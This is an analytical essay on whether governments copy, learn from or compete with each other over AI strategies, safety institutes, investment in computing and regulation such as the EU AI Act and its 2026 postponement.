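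The UN bodies' documents overlap very little with national strategies, and Singh and colleagues conclude that these bodies have not spread norms from the top down. Their method doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The World Health Organization writes about health, so its vocabulary would differ from a national strategy's however influential it was. A government could also take its whole ethics chapter from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and the borrowing would hardly show in a comparison of entire documents.

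Singh, Shehu and colleagues say in *Entangled Narratives* (2025) that their results challenge and refine theories that attribute differences between countries to geopolitical competition, imitation or top-down influence. The 2026 article concludes that there are great powers in AI but that "the rest are not followers". In *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), an essay for Project Syndicate, Singh adds that influence can start with poorer countries, citing India's digital identity and payments system, which other developing countries are imitating.

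The evidence counts against the idea that small countries copy a great power's strategy, but it is much less informative about rivalry between the great powers. Singh describes both the American and the Chinese strategies as concerned mainly with global dominance, research and scientific expertise. However, two governments can write in completely different terms and still watch each other's spending closely. Singh also calls the shared vocabulary a sign of learning, but the topics cannot show whether a government changed its mind about anything.

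### No American, European or Chinese bloc

Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers, who run a platform that maps AI policies, reached a similar conclusion about blocs by a different method in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026). They scored the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on how much attention it gives to ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, the workforce and climate. The scores reflect the text's meaning rather than particular keywords, so two strategies can have similar scores even if they use different words. The strategies fell into four clusters, none of which is an American, European or Chinese camp.

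The two analyses often put the same country in different company:

| Country | Shares a topic with (Singh and colleagues) | Shares a cluster with (Antoine and Chalmers) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No other country | Britain, Italy, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| China | No other country | India, Japan, Argentina, Estonia |
| Germany | Most EU members | France, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Italy | Most EU members | United States, Sweden, Colombia, Ethiopia |
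| Argentina | Most Latin American countries, Spain | China, India, Peru, Greece |
| Japan | South Korea | China, India, Singapore |
| Finland | Sweden | Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

Some of the differences come from the choice of document. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and say that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map. The rest probably come from what each team measured. Germany and Italy, for example, use similar vocabulary but stress different things.

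The two methods produce such different groupings that it would be rash to infer from any one grouping that its members copied each other. No one thinks Estonia copied its strategy from China, for example. Under both methods, however, neither the United States nor China has a recognisable set of followers. The EU's position is less certain, because its members group together by vocabulary but not by emphasis.

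### What governments could have learned from

AI strategies have produced few visible results for other governments to learn from. The effects in the study by Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues are small and uncertain, so they would give a minister no good reason either to copy other countries' strategies or to avoid them.

Research on narrower policies also came late. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues assembled data on AI patents and AI innovation policies in 42 countries for *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, which they describe as the first study of these policies' effects. An early draft reported that AI scientists became less productive, relative to those elsewhere, after their governments introduced support policies. The policies may still have raised total output if public money drew less experienced people into the field, lowering average productivity.

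Even the basic indicators are unreliable. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) compares two extracts of the same index of AI hiring, downloaded at different times, for 208 combinations of country and year. The correlation between them is 0.447, so one extract accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The index is positive in 200 cases in the older extract and 119 in the newer one, so in at least 81 cases, whether a government saw a positive figure would have depended on when it downloaded the data.

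Canada has the longest record for others to study, but it is ambiguous. Canadian governments put research first in the 2017 strategy and again in its 2022 update. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), only 12.2 percent of Canadian businesses reported using AI in mid-2025. In June 2026 the government released a new strategy, promising free AI training for everyone and aiming to raise business adoption to 60 percent by 2034. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a strong research programme does not by itself get AI into most firms, but they could not tell whether Canada would have done worse without one. Canada may also have changed direction because it learned from its own experience, which would not be diffusion.

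Governments that learn from the leaders also cannot easily tell whether strategy caused the leaders' success. The United States has the strongest AI companies, but it also has the deepest venture capital markets and a long head start in computing. A government that copied the American strategy could easily be copying something that had little to do with American success.

### Learning how to write a strategy

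Governments can still learn how to approach AI policy, even if they do not know which policies work. Much of the guidance comes from international organisations. The OECD adopted principles on AI in May 2019, with five recommendations for governments: invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, create a supportive policy environment, train people and prepare for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally. These match five of Faveri and Bhasin's eleven broad approaches fairly well. A government that followed the OECD's list would be counted as using all five without reading another country's strategy. The principles also call for transparent, explainable and robust AI, which may be why explainability and reliability became more common in national strategies after 2020.

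UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. UNESCO then produced a readiness assessment, a long questionnaire on a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. Governments complete it with UNESCO's help. The OECD is now developing a policy toolkit. Its *AI governance in Africa* draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials and experts from 12 African countries. The French development agency and the British foreign ministry supported the workshop with money and technical help. Funding of this kind gives donor countries some influence over which questions are discussed.

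Consultants do similar work. BCG's *Framing a National AI Strategy with ASPIRE* describes a six-element framework that the firm developed while advising governments on their strategies. This is Galton's problem again, since two governments that hire the same firm may publish similar strategies without looking at each other's. A World Bank report seems more useful for learning in the strict sense, because it compares the advantages and difficulties of four ways to govern AI: industry self-governance, non-binding rules, supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, and binding law.

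Policy advisers also study other countries directly. In *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) looked at the strategies of Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore for Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations. All four countries are rich and friendly to the Netherlands, and neither the United States nor China is among them. Simmons and Elkins found a similar pattern in economic policy, where governments tended to follow countries that resembled their own.

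Singapore, one of the countries the Dutch researchers studied, does the same. In *Strategising AI at the National Level*, its Civil Service College reviews foreign strategies for Singaporean officials, including Britain's plan to make the public sector a model for buying AI and using it ethically. It also contrasts Italy, which at first banned ChatGPT, with the city of Boston, which embraced it and issued guidance to its staff. The College presents Boston's approach as a good way to build practical knowledge, but it was too early to know whether the city's services had improved. This is evidence that officials look abroad for ideas, to cities as well as national governments.

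Updated strategies should be the best place to look for learning, because a government writing its second plan has had time to see what happened to the first ones. In *The second generation of national AI strategies*, Radu identified eight governments that published updates between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Faveri and Bhasin write that later updates give more weight to computing power, control over national data, safety and the supply of skilled people, and attribute some of this to rising geopolitical tension.

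New chapters are poor evidence of learning, however, because a shortage of chips or a new kind of model could prompt them in many countries at once. Better evidence would be governments dropping programmes that had failed elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin count each update as a separate strategy, so their totals cannot show whether this happened. But they warn that governments tend to add new measures without removing old ones, which is roughly the opposite of learning from failure.

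### AI safety institutes as a test case

Between 2023 and 2025 governments copied each other's AI safety institutes, which are more distinctive than strategies. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at its international AI summit at Bletchley Park, to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The United States announced an institute of the same name that week. Japan followed in February 2024, Singapore in May, and Canada and South Korea in November. France and India announced theirs in January 2025, and by then an international network of institutes had held its first meeting, in San Francisco.

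A common shock cannot account for this. ChatGPT and its successors explain why many governments were worried about AI in 2023, but a worried government could have given the job to a regulator, a university or an intelligence agency. No country had an AI safety institute before November of that year, so two countries both having one is much stronger evidence of influence than both supporting research.

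Emulation fits how quickly the institutes spread, the name they shared, and the differences between them. Britain built its institute out of a task force with an initial £100 million. The American one was part of the national standards agency and got about $10 million from Congress in its first year. Singapore gave the title to an existing university research centre, and France set up a body to coordinate agencies it already had. Kenya and Australia were founding members of the network although neither had an institute. Membership may have been a large part of the attraction, since it gave smaller countries a seat beside the governments that could test the most advanced models. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argues that only networks of this general sort can keep up with AI, and that more countries should have access to them.

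Japan cannot have learned from the British institute's results, because it opened its own institute three months later, before there was anything to assess. It is more plausible that France and India did. By the time they acted, the British institute had published test results, released its testing software for anyone to use, and examined unreleased models with its American counterpart. This showed that a government body could get access to companies' models and do competent work on them, though it did not prove that the institutes made AI safer.

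Competition also played a part, mostly over prestige. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had said he wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, and the American announcement came one day before the British institute's launch. But in April 2024 the two governments agreed to work together on testing, which rivals don't usually do. There is no sign of coercion, since no government is known to have made setting up an institute a condition of anything.

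In February 2025, however, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later the AI Action Plan assigned the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. This was competition in a much stronger sense, because evaluating a rival's products had become part of the American institute's work.

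Britain's renaming came four months before the American one, so Britain cannot have copied the American change, though it may have anticipated it. Three days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the British government had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. That would be accommodation to a stronger state, but without minutes or testimony it is a guess based on timing. The American change has a simpler cause, a new president who had taken office in January and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours.

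When Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, most of the other governments didn't follow, which suggests they hadn't merely been imitating the two countries. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all kept the word through 2025, although the network of institutes dropped it that December. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, months after Britain and the United States had renamed theirs.

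## Competition for investment, talent and computing power

A government can copy another country's AI safety institute for a few million dollars a year, but data centres cost billions. If governments are competing over AI, they should be spending money to attract companies, researchers and computing power, and spending more when a rival offers more.

### How a bidding contest works

Suppose a company is choosing between two countries for a data centre. Cheaper electricity in country A would save the company €40 million. The project is worth €200 million to A's government in taxes, jobs and expertise, and €150 million to B's. If neither government offers anything, the company builds in A. But B can afford to offer up to €150 million, and A would then have to pay €110 million to keep a project it would otherwise have got for free. If B decides the project is worth €10 million more and raises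 its offer to match, A has to add €10 million too. A will not offer more than €200 million, because the subsidy would then exceed what the project is worth to it.

Each government matches the other's bids euro for euro, up to what its officials think the project is worth. A minister who believes that one data centre will decide the country's economic future will therefore bid far more than one who values it by the jobs it would create.

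Governments can also compete with visas, electricity and public computing. A ministry can change a visa rule in months, while a new grid connection may take years. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of the H-1B, the American visa for skilled workers, and filled the quota within two days. This is unusually clear evidence of competition because Canada explicitly aimed the offer at another country's workers.

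The best evidence that governments are competing for investment is usually which countries they respond to. If France is competing for investment, it should react faster and more strongly to a British offer than to the same offer from a country that attracts different investors. It should also feel able to offer less if Britain withdraws. Announced totals are a poor guide to this competition because leaders tend to add together company plans, foreign pledges and budgets that no parliament has approved.

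### Britain and France

Britain and France are similar in size and want many of the same researchers and investors. On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI by 2022. Four weeks later the British government announced a deal for its AI sector worth up to £950 million, with contributions from government, industry and universities. Both plans were well under way before either government could have seen the other's, so the timing is not evidence that Britain was responding to France. The French government had commissioned the report behind its plan in September 2017, and Britain had promised its deal that November.

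The announcements of early 2025 look more like responses to one another. On 13 January Britain published a plan to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. On 21 January President Trump and several companies announced Stargate, an American data centre project worth up to $500 billion. On 9 February Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France. *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) reports that he presented it as France's answer to Stargate. The investment came to about €1,600 per French resident, compared with about $1,500 per American resident for Stargate. On 11 February the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion.

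We would expect a competing country to scale its response to its rival's, but France's rival here was the United States, not Britain. No one could have negotiated €109 billion of deals in the 19 days after the Stargate announcement. Macron was hosting an international AI summit that week, and he more likely gathered projects already in preparation and measured their total against Stargate.

Most of the €109 billion was private or foreign money. The United Arab Emirates accounted for €30 billion to €50 billion, and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, for €20 billion. By comparison, France's 2021 AI strategy came to €2.22 billion, including private co-financing.

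A new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. In June 2025 it restored up to £750 million, for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. A government watching its rivals closely would probably not have made that cut during a worldwide investment boom.

### The EU's gigafactories

In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission proposed up to five AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models. The number had risen to seven by the time the EU's joint supercomputing body opened bidding in July 2026. Four are to have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

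The programme's headline figure is €30 billion. DW (2026) reports that €10 billion would come from the EU and its members and €20 billion from private investors. But Open Future, a think tank, puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. That makes roughly €2 billion, or a fifteenth of the headline figure. Most of the remaining public money depends on the next EU budget, which member states have not yet agreed on.

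The public money will mainly buy computing time, so the EU will not pay most of it until a data centre is working. EuroHPC JU, the supercomputing body, expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

In September 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none. Bidders often wait until the last few days, so the lack of bids doesn't prove that companies had lost interest.

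Officials have given two reasons for the programme. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU wants to close the gap with the United States and China. EuroHPC JU's announcement cites technological leadership and strategic autonomy but names neither country. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), stresses that the EU relies on outsiders for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

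EU members are also competing with each other to host the sites. Portugal is offering up to €200 million for computing time at Sines, a port with undersea cables and plenty of power, and EuroHPC would match it, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). But the EU created this contest and limited the number of winners, so Portugal may be responding more to the prize than to any other bidder. Neighbours can also bid together. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports on a joint effort by Nokia, Telia and three other companies.

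### Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates come closest to the textbook case of two economic rivals. Both have cheap energy and a lot of capital, and both want to be the region's technology hub. The Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, and Saudi Arabia set up a national data and AI authority in 2019. Wang describes an aggressive race between the two, even though they are allies.

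The most pointed Saudi move extended beyond AI. In February 2021 the Saudi government announced that from 2024 its agencies would stop signing contracts with foreign companies whose regional headquarters were outside the kingdom. The announcement did not name the Emirates, but many of those headquarters were in Dubai, which made the target clear.

The AI deals are harder to interpret. On 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company called Humain. Three days later the Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Competition would explain two such announcements in one week, but so would Trump's visit to the region. *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports that he brought more than three dozen American chief executives with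 him. In November the US government approved chip exports to Humain and to G42, its Emirati counterpart, with the same ceiling for each. The Saudi and Emirati governments may have pressed for equal treatment, but the United States made the decision.

Yew and colleagues put the deals from Trump's trip at more than $600 billion. The White House used the same figure for what Saudi Arabia had promised to invest in the United States across many industries, so it doesn't measure AI spending in the Gulf. Public and private money are also hard to separate, because the biggest Gulf investors are state funds. One of them, Abu Dhabi's MGX, is a partner in Stargate. The Emirates' large investments in American and French data centres make more sense as a way to earn returns and stay on good terms with suppliers than if the country only wanted to draw AI investment away from others.

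### Japan, South Korea and India

In November 2024 the Japanese government promised at least ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI by 2030, much of it for chip manufacturing. Chatham House, a British think tank, attributes Japan's interest in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can develop or run with its own resources, to productivity, the protection of its data and "a sharp decline in the working population". That decline would give Japan a reason to automate regardless of what South Korea did.

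South Korean President Lee Jae-myung wants his country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and his government proposed ₩10.1 trillion of AI spending for 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. He told parliament that a country that is a day late in AI falls a generation behind. Since the United States and China hold the top two places, South Korea is competing for third with countries such as Britain, France and Japan. A target based on rank can force a government to spend more whenever its rivals do, but one budget increase is not enough evidence to tell whether South Korea is doing this.

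India's early spending on AI fell far behind its announced plan. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which includes subsidised computing. The government budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the first year and later cut that to 1.7 billion, less than 2 percent of the total. On 30 January 2025, ten days after China's DeepSeek released its R1 model, the technology minister announced that India would build its own foundation models. The timing suggests that DeepSeek's release made the government move faster, but the 2024 plan already included Indian models. The minister also said that India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, which suggests the government was at least as interested in using the technology safely as in beating China.

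### Whether perceived rivalry leads to more investment

Wang argues that governments invest more when their leaders perceive sharper technological rivalry. For the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, Wang collected statements by leaders and official bodies since 2017, then examined policies, funding and new institutions for signs that the state had become more capable. In their editorial for the journal issue containing the article, Hu, Zhang and Galligan (2025) say the cases reveal "a clear pattern".

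The cases fit the argument fairly well. American officials name China as a rival, and the US government has gone furthest in directing markets, for example by restricting chip exports. French leaders object to American and Chinese dominance but don't name a particular competitor, and Wang rates their response as weaker. Brazil faces no serious regional rival, and Wang finds its efforts modest. Singapore's leaders describe AI as a matter of national survival, and Wang rates its response higher than one might expect for a small state.

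However, Wang picked four countries that had all strengthened their AI capacity. This follows the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, in which a researcher takes cases with the same outcome and looks for a shared cause. The method cannot show what happens where the cause is missing. The sample includes no country that invested heavily without seeing rivals, and none that saw rivals everywhere and did nothing. Either would be strong evidence against the theory. All four also experienced the release of ChatGPT, which Singapore's 2023 strategy mentions in its preface.

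Wang's measures of cause and effect also overlap. The evidence of greater state capacity includes policy documents and statements that reflect leaders' perceptions of competition, so a government that talks more about rivals can score higher on both perceived competition and state capacity. Wang also suggests that greater capacity sharpens leaders' sense of rivalry, so a correlation between the two would not show which caused the other.

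The sums of money in the table below, and the ratings of each state's ability to mobilise resources, come from Wang. The last column divides each sum by the state's 2024 GDP.

| Country | Sum | Rating | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $500 billion (Stargate) | Very strong | 1.7% |
| France | More than €10 billion | Strong | 0.3% |
| Brazil | About $4 billion | Moderate | 0.2% |
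| Singapore | About $10 billion | Strong | 1.8% |

This ranking matches the theory reasonably well, but only because Wang compares a mostly private American project with a much smaller French fund. The €109 billion Macron announced is more comparable to Stargate, and it equals 3.7 percent of French GDP, more than twice Stargate's share of American GDP. On that comparison, the country without a clearly named rival promised the most relative to its GDP. All these figures are announcements, so they do not show which government spent the most.

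### An experiment with firms

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without borders?*, ran a controlled experiment on how firms, rather than governments, react to rivals. In late 2025 they surveyed 3,316 companies in 12 EU countries and asked each to guess what share of similar companies had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They gave a random half the true figures, then asked all the companies what share of their investment would go to AI over the next year.

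Most companies had guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for domestic competitors and 7 for foreign ones. Companies that saw the true figures planned to put 10.1 percent of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the rest. Baumann and colleagues then used the random variation in beliefs to separate the effect of domestic competitors from that of foreign ones. When a company expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest, it raised the share of its own investment planned for AI by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect.

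A company might follow its domestic peers because it fears losing customers to them, or because their choices suggest that AI works in conditions like its own. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger effect in less concentrated markets, which fits the first explanation, but they do not claim to have fully separated the two. An earlier experiment in Italy had similar results for robots, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?*

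The experiment does not show that governments also ignore foreign rivals. A local business such as a bakery can ignore foreign ones, but a government's main competitors are foreign by definition. The foreign companies in the experiment were all in Germany, France and Italy, so the results do not show how European companies react to American or Chinese ones. The companies also reported what they planned to do rather than what they actually spent.

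However, the experiment weakens one reason to expect governments to compete. Ministers often worry that their companies will fall behind foreign ones, and companies that react to foreign competitors might pass that pressure on to the government. The companies in the experiment mostly did not react to foreign competitors. The design is also better than that of any available study of governments, because it randomly selected who learned about their competitors. Researchers could run a similar experiment on officials by showing a random half of them what other countries actually spend and asking all of them to set a budget.

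### Insurance or an attempt to overtake

Much of the spending outside the United States and China may be insurance against foreign companies raising prices, withdrawing a service or having to obey their own government's export controls. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes the usual view of AI sovereignty, in which every country except the United States and China is structurally dependent on one or both of them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match either country, but that middle powers can preserve real choice by working together.

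A government that buys computing power as insurance is also responding to the leaders, but it aims to cover its own needs rather than keep up with them. Suppose a country needs 100 units of computing power to keep its hospitals, tax office and army running if foreign suppliers cut it off, and it has 40 at home. For insurance, it buys 60 more. If American capacity then doubles from 10,000 units to 20,000, it still needs only those 60. A government that wants to maintain 5 percent of American capacity has to go from 500 units to 1,000. New export controls should therefore have a bigger effect on the government seeking insurance, and new American data centres on the one trying to keep up.

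The difference is less clear in practice, because an insurer also has to keep buying computing power if useful models need more and more of it. Open models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this pressure. *The Great AI Game* describes a consistent pattern in which they catch up with the leading models within months, giving second-rank states access to modern AI without having to train it.

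The EU's programme is partly insurance against dependence on foreign AI and partly an attempt to stay within reach of the leaders. Von der Leyen called a European AI "essential for our future independence". But the sites are also supposed to be large enough to train frontier models, and the EU would not need seven of them just to keep public services running.

Many of these projects offer less protection against being cut off by foreign suppliers than their names suggest. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the gigafactories would still use American chips. Jang, in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, argues that the term "sovereign AI" often hides deep dependence on companies such as Nvidia, the main American supplier of AI chips. The projects still offer some protection, since a chip already installed in Finland is harder to cut off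 than a cloud service run from Seattle. But *Who Can Change Course?* points out that a model hosted at home may still need foreign software and updates, and that changing cloud providers can mean rewriting applications, moving large amounts of data and retraining staff.

Suppliers have an interest in promoting this kind of insurance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been pitching sovereign AI to governments since at least 2023, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. Several governments could announce similar projects in the same year because the same suppliers had pitched to them all. Sovereign AI programmes can also strengthen the companies they are supposed to protect against, because most of the money for chips goes to American suppliers, who can use it to develop the next generation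 of chips.

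## How AI regulation spreads and what holds it back

Governments influence each other's rules as well as their spending, and two theories predict opposite results. In the Brussels effect, EU rules spread abroad when companies apply them everywhere or other governments copy them. In regulatory competition, governments weaken their rules, or never adopt any, because they fear losing companies to countries that regulate less and falling behind those countries in technology.

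The obvious test case is the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems in areas like hiring, policing and healthcare (Nolan 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act*). It applies to any company that offers AI to Europeans, wherever the company is based.

### What makes strict rules spread

When the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast its influence abroad. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread through both companies and governments. Building on the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford, they listed five conditions that make companies more likely to sell EU-compliant products in countries that do not require them:

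- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules on at least some points.
- EU regulators can write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product more expensive or less capable.
- Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

EU rules spread when selling one compliant product everywhere costs companies less than maintaining two versions. Suppose a company earns €20 million a year from hiring software in the EU and stays in the market because compliance would cost it only €6 million. Keeping a separate, looser version for the rest of the world would cost another €3 million. The company will sell the compliant version everywhere if doing so would lose it less than €3 million of business abroad, and keep two versions if it would lose more. Siegmann and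 Anderljung therefore expected the strongest effect for products with global markets, such as medical devices, and a weaker one for credit scoring and government systems, which companies tend to adapt to each country anyway.

Governments can adopt EU rules for four reasons. They may think the rules will meet their own goals. This is called emulation if they copy the rules before seeing results, and learning if they wait for results first. Governments may also adopt international standards that the EU helped to write. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU may also make access to its market conditional on similar rules, which is coercion.

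### What pulls rules down

Regulatory competition can weaken AI rules only if the rules burden companies enough to change where or how fast they develop AI, or if governments believe they do. Governments must also fear losing or slowing that development more than they fear the harms the rules prevent.

Countries are unlikely to draw companies away from the EU by offering looser rules than the AI Act, because moving doesn't exempt a company that still sells there. A company that sells hiring software in France has to comply whether it is based in Paris or Texas. By contrast, a company can avoid a tax on data centres by building them elsewhere. Strict rules could still slow European companies down if they sell mostly at home while their American competitors can develop a product for American customers first.

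The expected costs were fairly modest. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the Commission estimated that its proposal would add 6 to 10 percent to investment in high-risk systems, which would make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. If high-risk systems receive the same share of investment, the average added cost across all AI is 0.3 to 1.5 percent. A study for the Commission put the cost for high-risk systems at up to 17 percent, which would raise the top of that range to about 2.6 percent. These figures leave out the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. An average cost of this size is unlikely to decide a contest with the United States, but the cost for high-risk systems could matter a good deal to a small company that sells nothing else.

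### What other countries took from the EU

Four countries with large economies considered AI laws while the EU was writing its own or soon afterwards.

| Country | Outcome | Similar to the AI Act | Different from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | One law for the whole economy; extra duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare; labels on AI-generated content | No banned uses; fines of at most ₩30 million (about €18,000); many measures to promote the industry |
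| Japan | AI promotion law of May 2025 | One law for the whole economy | No risk categories or fines; the government can investigate problems and give companies guidance |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025 | Banned uses; a high-risk category; impact assessments; fines linked to turnover | Payment for copyright holders; more extensive rights for people affected by AI |
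| Canada | The government introduced a bill in 2022, and it lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems; fines linked to worldwide revenue | Left most of the detail to later regulations |

South Korea's law is the closest to the EU's among those that passed. Like the EU's, it requires operators of high-impact AI to manage risks, provide human oversight and be able to explain results. But the EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking its high-risk rules. South Korea's fines are much smaller, and its government said it would not impose them for at least a year. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's requirements to spread more easily than the structure of its law, because many countries seemed to prefer regulating one sector at a time. South Korea adopted something like both the requirements and the structure.

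It is harder to tell how much of this came from the EU. South Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the final law merged 19 of them. They probably would have passed some AI law anyway, though they seem to have taken the special category for risky uses from the AI Act.

The evidence of copying is better for Brazil, because a participant acknowledged it. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the legislator in charge of an earlier bill in the lower house named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for changes to the bill. They still thought Brazil might choose a looser, sector-by-sector approach, but the Senate's bill was much closer to the AI Act.

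Canada's AI bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills. His successor's government chose not to revive it, and its AI minister emphasized adoption and economic benefits over regulation. Regulatory competition could explain that choice, but the original lapse had a domestic cause.

Japan best fits the idea of regulatory competition. In February 2024 a team from the governing party proposed binding duties, with penalties, for developers of the most advanced models. The law that parliament passed 15 months later had no penalties, and the government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. However, Japanese governments have often preferred guidance to fines, so Japan might have left out penalties even without foreign competition.

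EU ideas spread more easily as voluntary principles than as binding law. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the OECD's 2019 principles included many concepts from the EU's ethics guidelines. New Zealand's AI Forum, an industry association, credited those guidelines in its own principles. Such credit is better evidence of influence than similar wording, but New Zealand has not since passed a law like the AI Act.

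Nobody can yet properly test whether companies will apply the EU's high-risk rules worldwide, because the rules have not taken effect in the EU. The early signs for general-purpose models are mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, while Meta refused. Signing shows that a company intends to stay in the European market, not that it will follow the code outside Europe. In 2024 Meta also withheld some new models from the EU while releasing them elsewhere, so at least one large company was willing to treat Europe separately.

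### Why the EU postponed its own rules

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The compliance deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force six days before the first of the original deadlines. As a result, South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the similar European ones.

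National Law Review warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models and added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. But some of the loosening is permanent. The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk, and moved AI in machinery mostly to separate machinery rules.

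The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards, which are supposed to tell companies in detail how to meet the Act's general requirements, were late. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering them. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives this as a reason in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. It also cites member states' delays in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, describes the same two delays.

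Missing standards clearly made the original date difficult to meet, but they do not explain why the EU also permanently narrowed a definition, and they only partly explain the form of the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates above. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the member states rejected that link and chose fixed dates. Companies therefore get the full delay even if the standards are ready early. Still, fixed dates are easier to plan for, which is reason enough to prefer them.

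Fear of falling behind is more visible in the Commission's explanation than in the final law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) begins with the aim of strengthening European competitiveness and later mentions making the EU a global leader in AI. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, the member states call the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". None of the law's 47 recitals names the United States, China or any other rival.

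European politicians and companies had spoken more openly. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, whose report on Europe's lag behind the United States and China had shaped the Commission's programme, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In June, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Poland had already suggested a pause and the Czech Republic had asked for a delay of at least two years. Airbus and the French AI company Mistral joined an open letter that also asked for a two-year delay. They were worried about foreign competitors, but they also had ordinary complaints about the cost and complexity of the rules.

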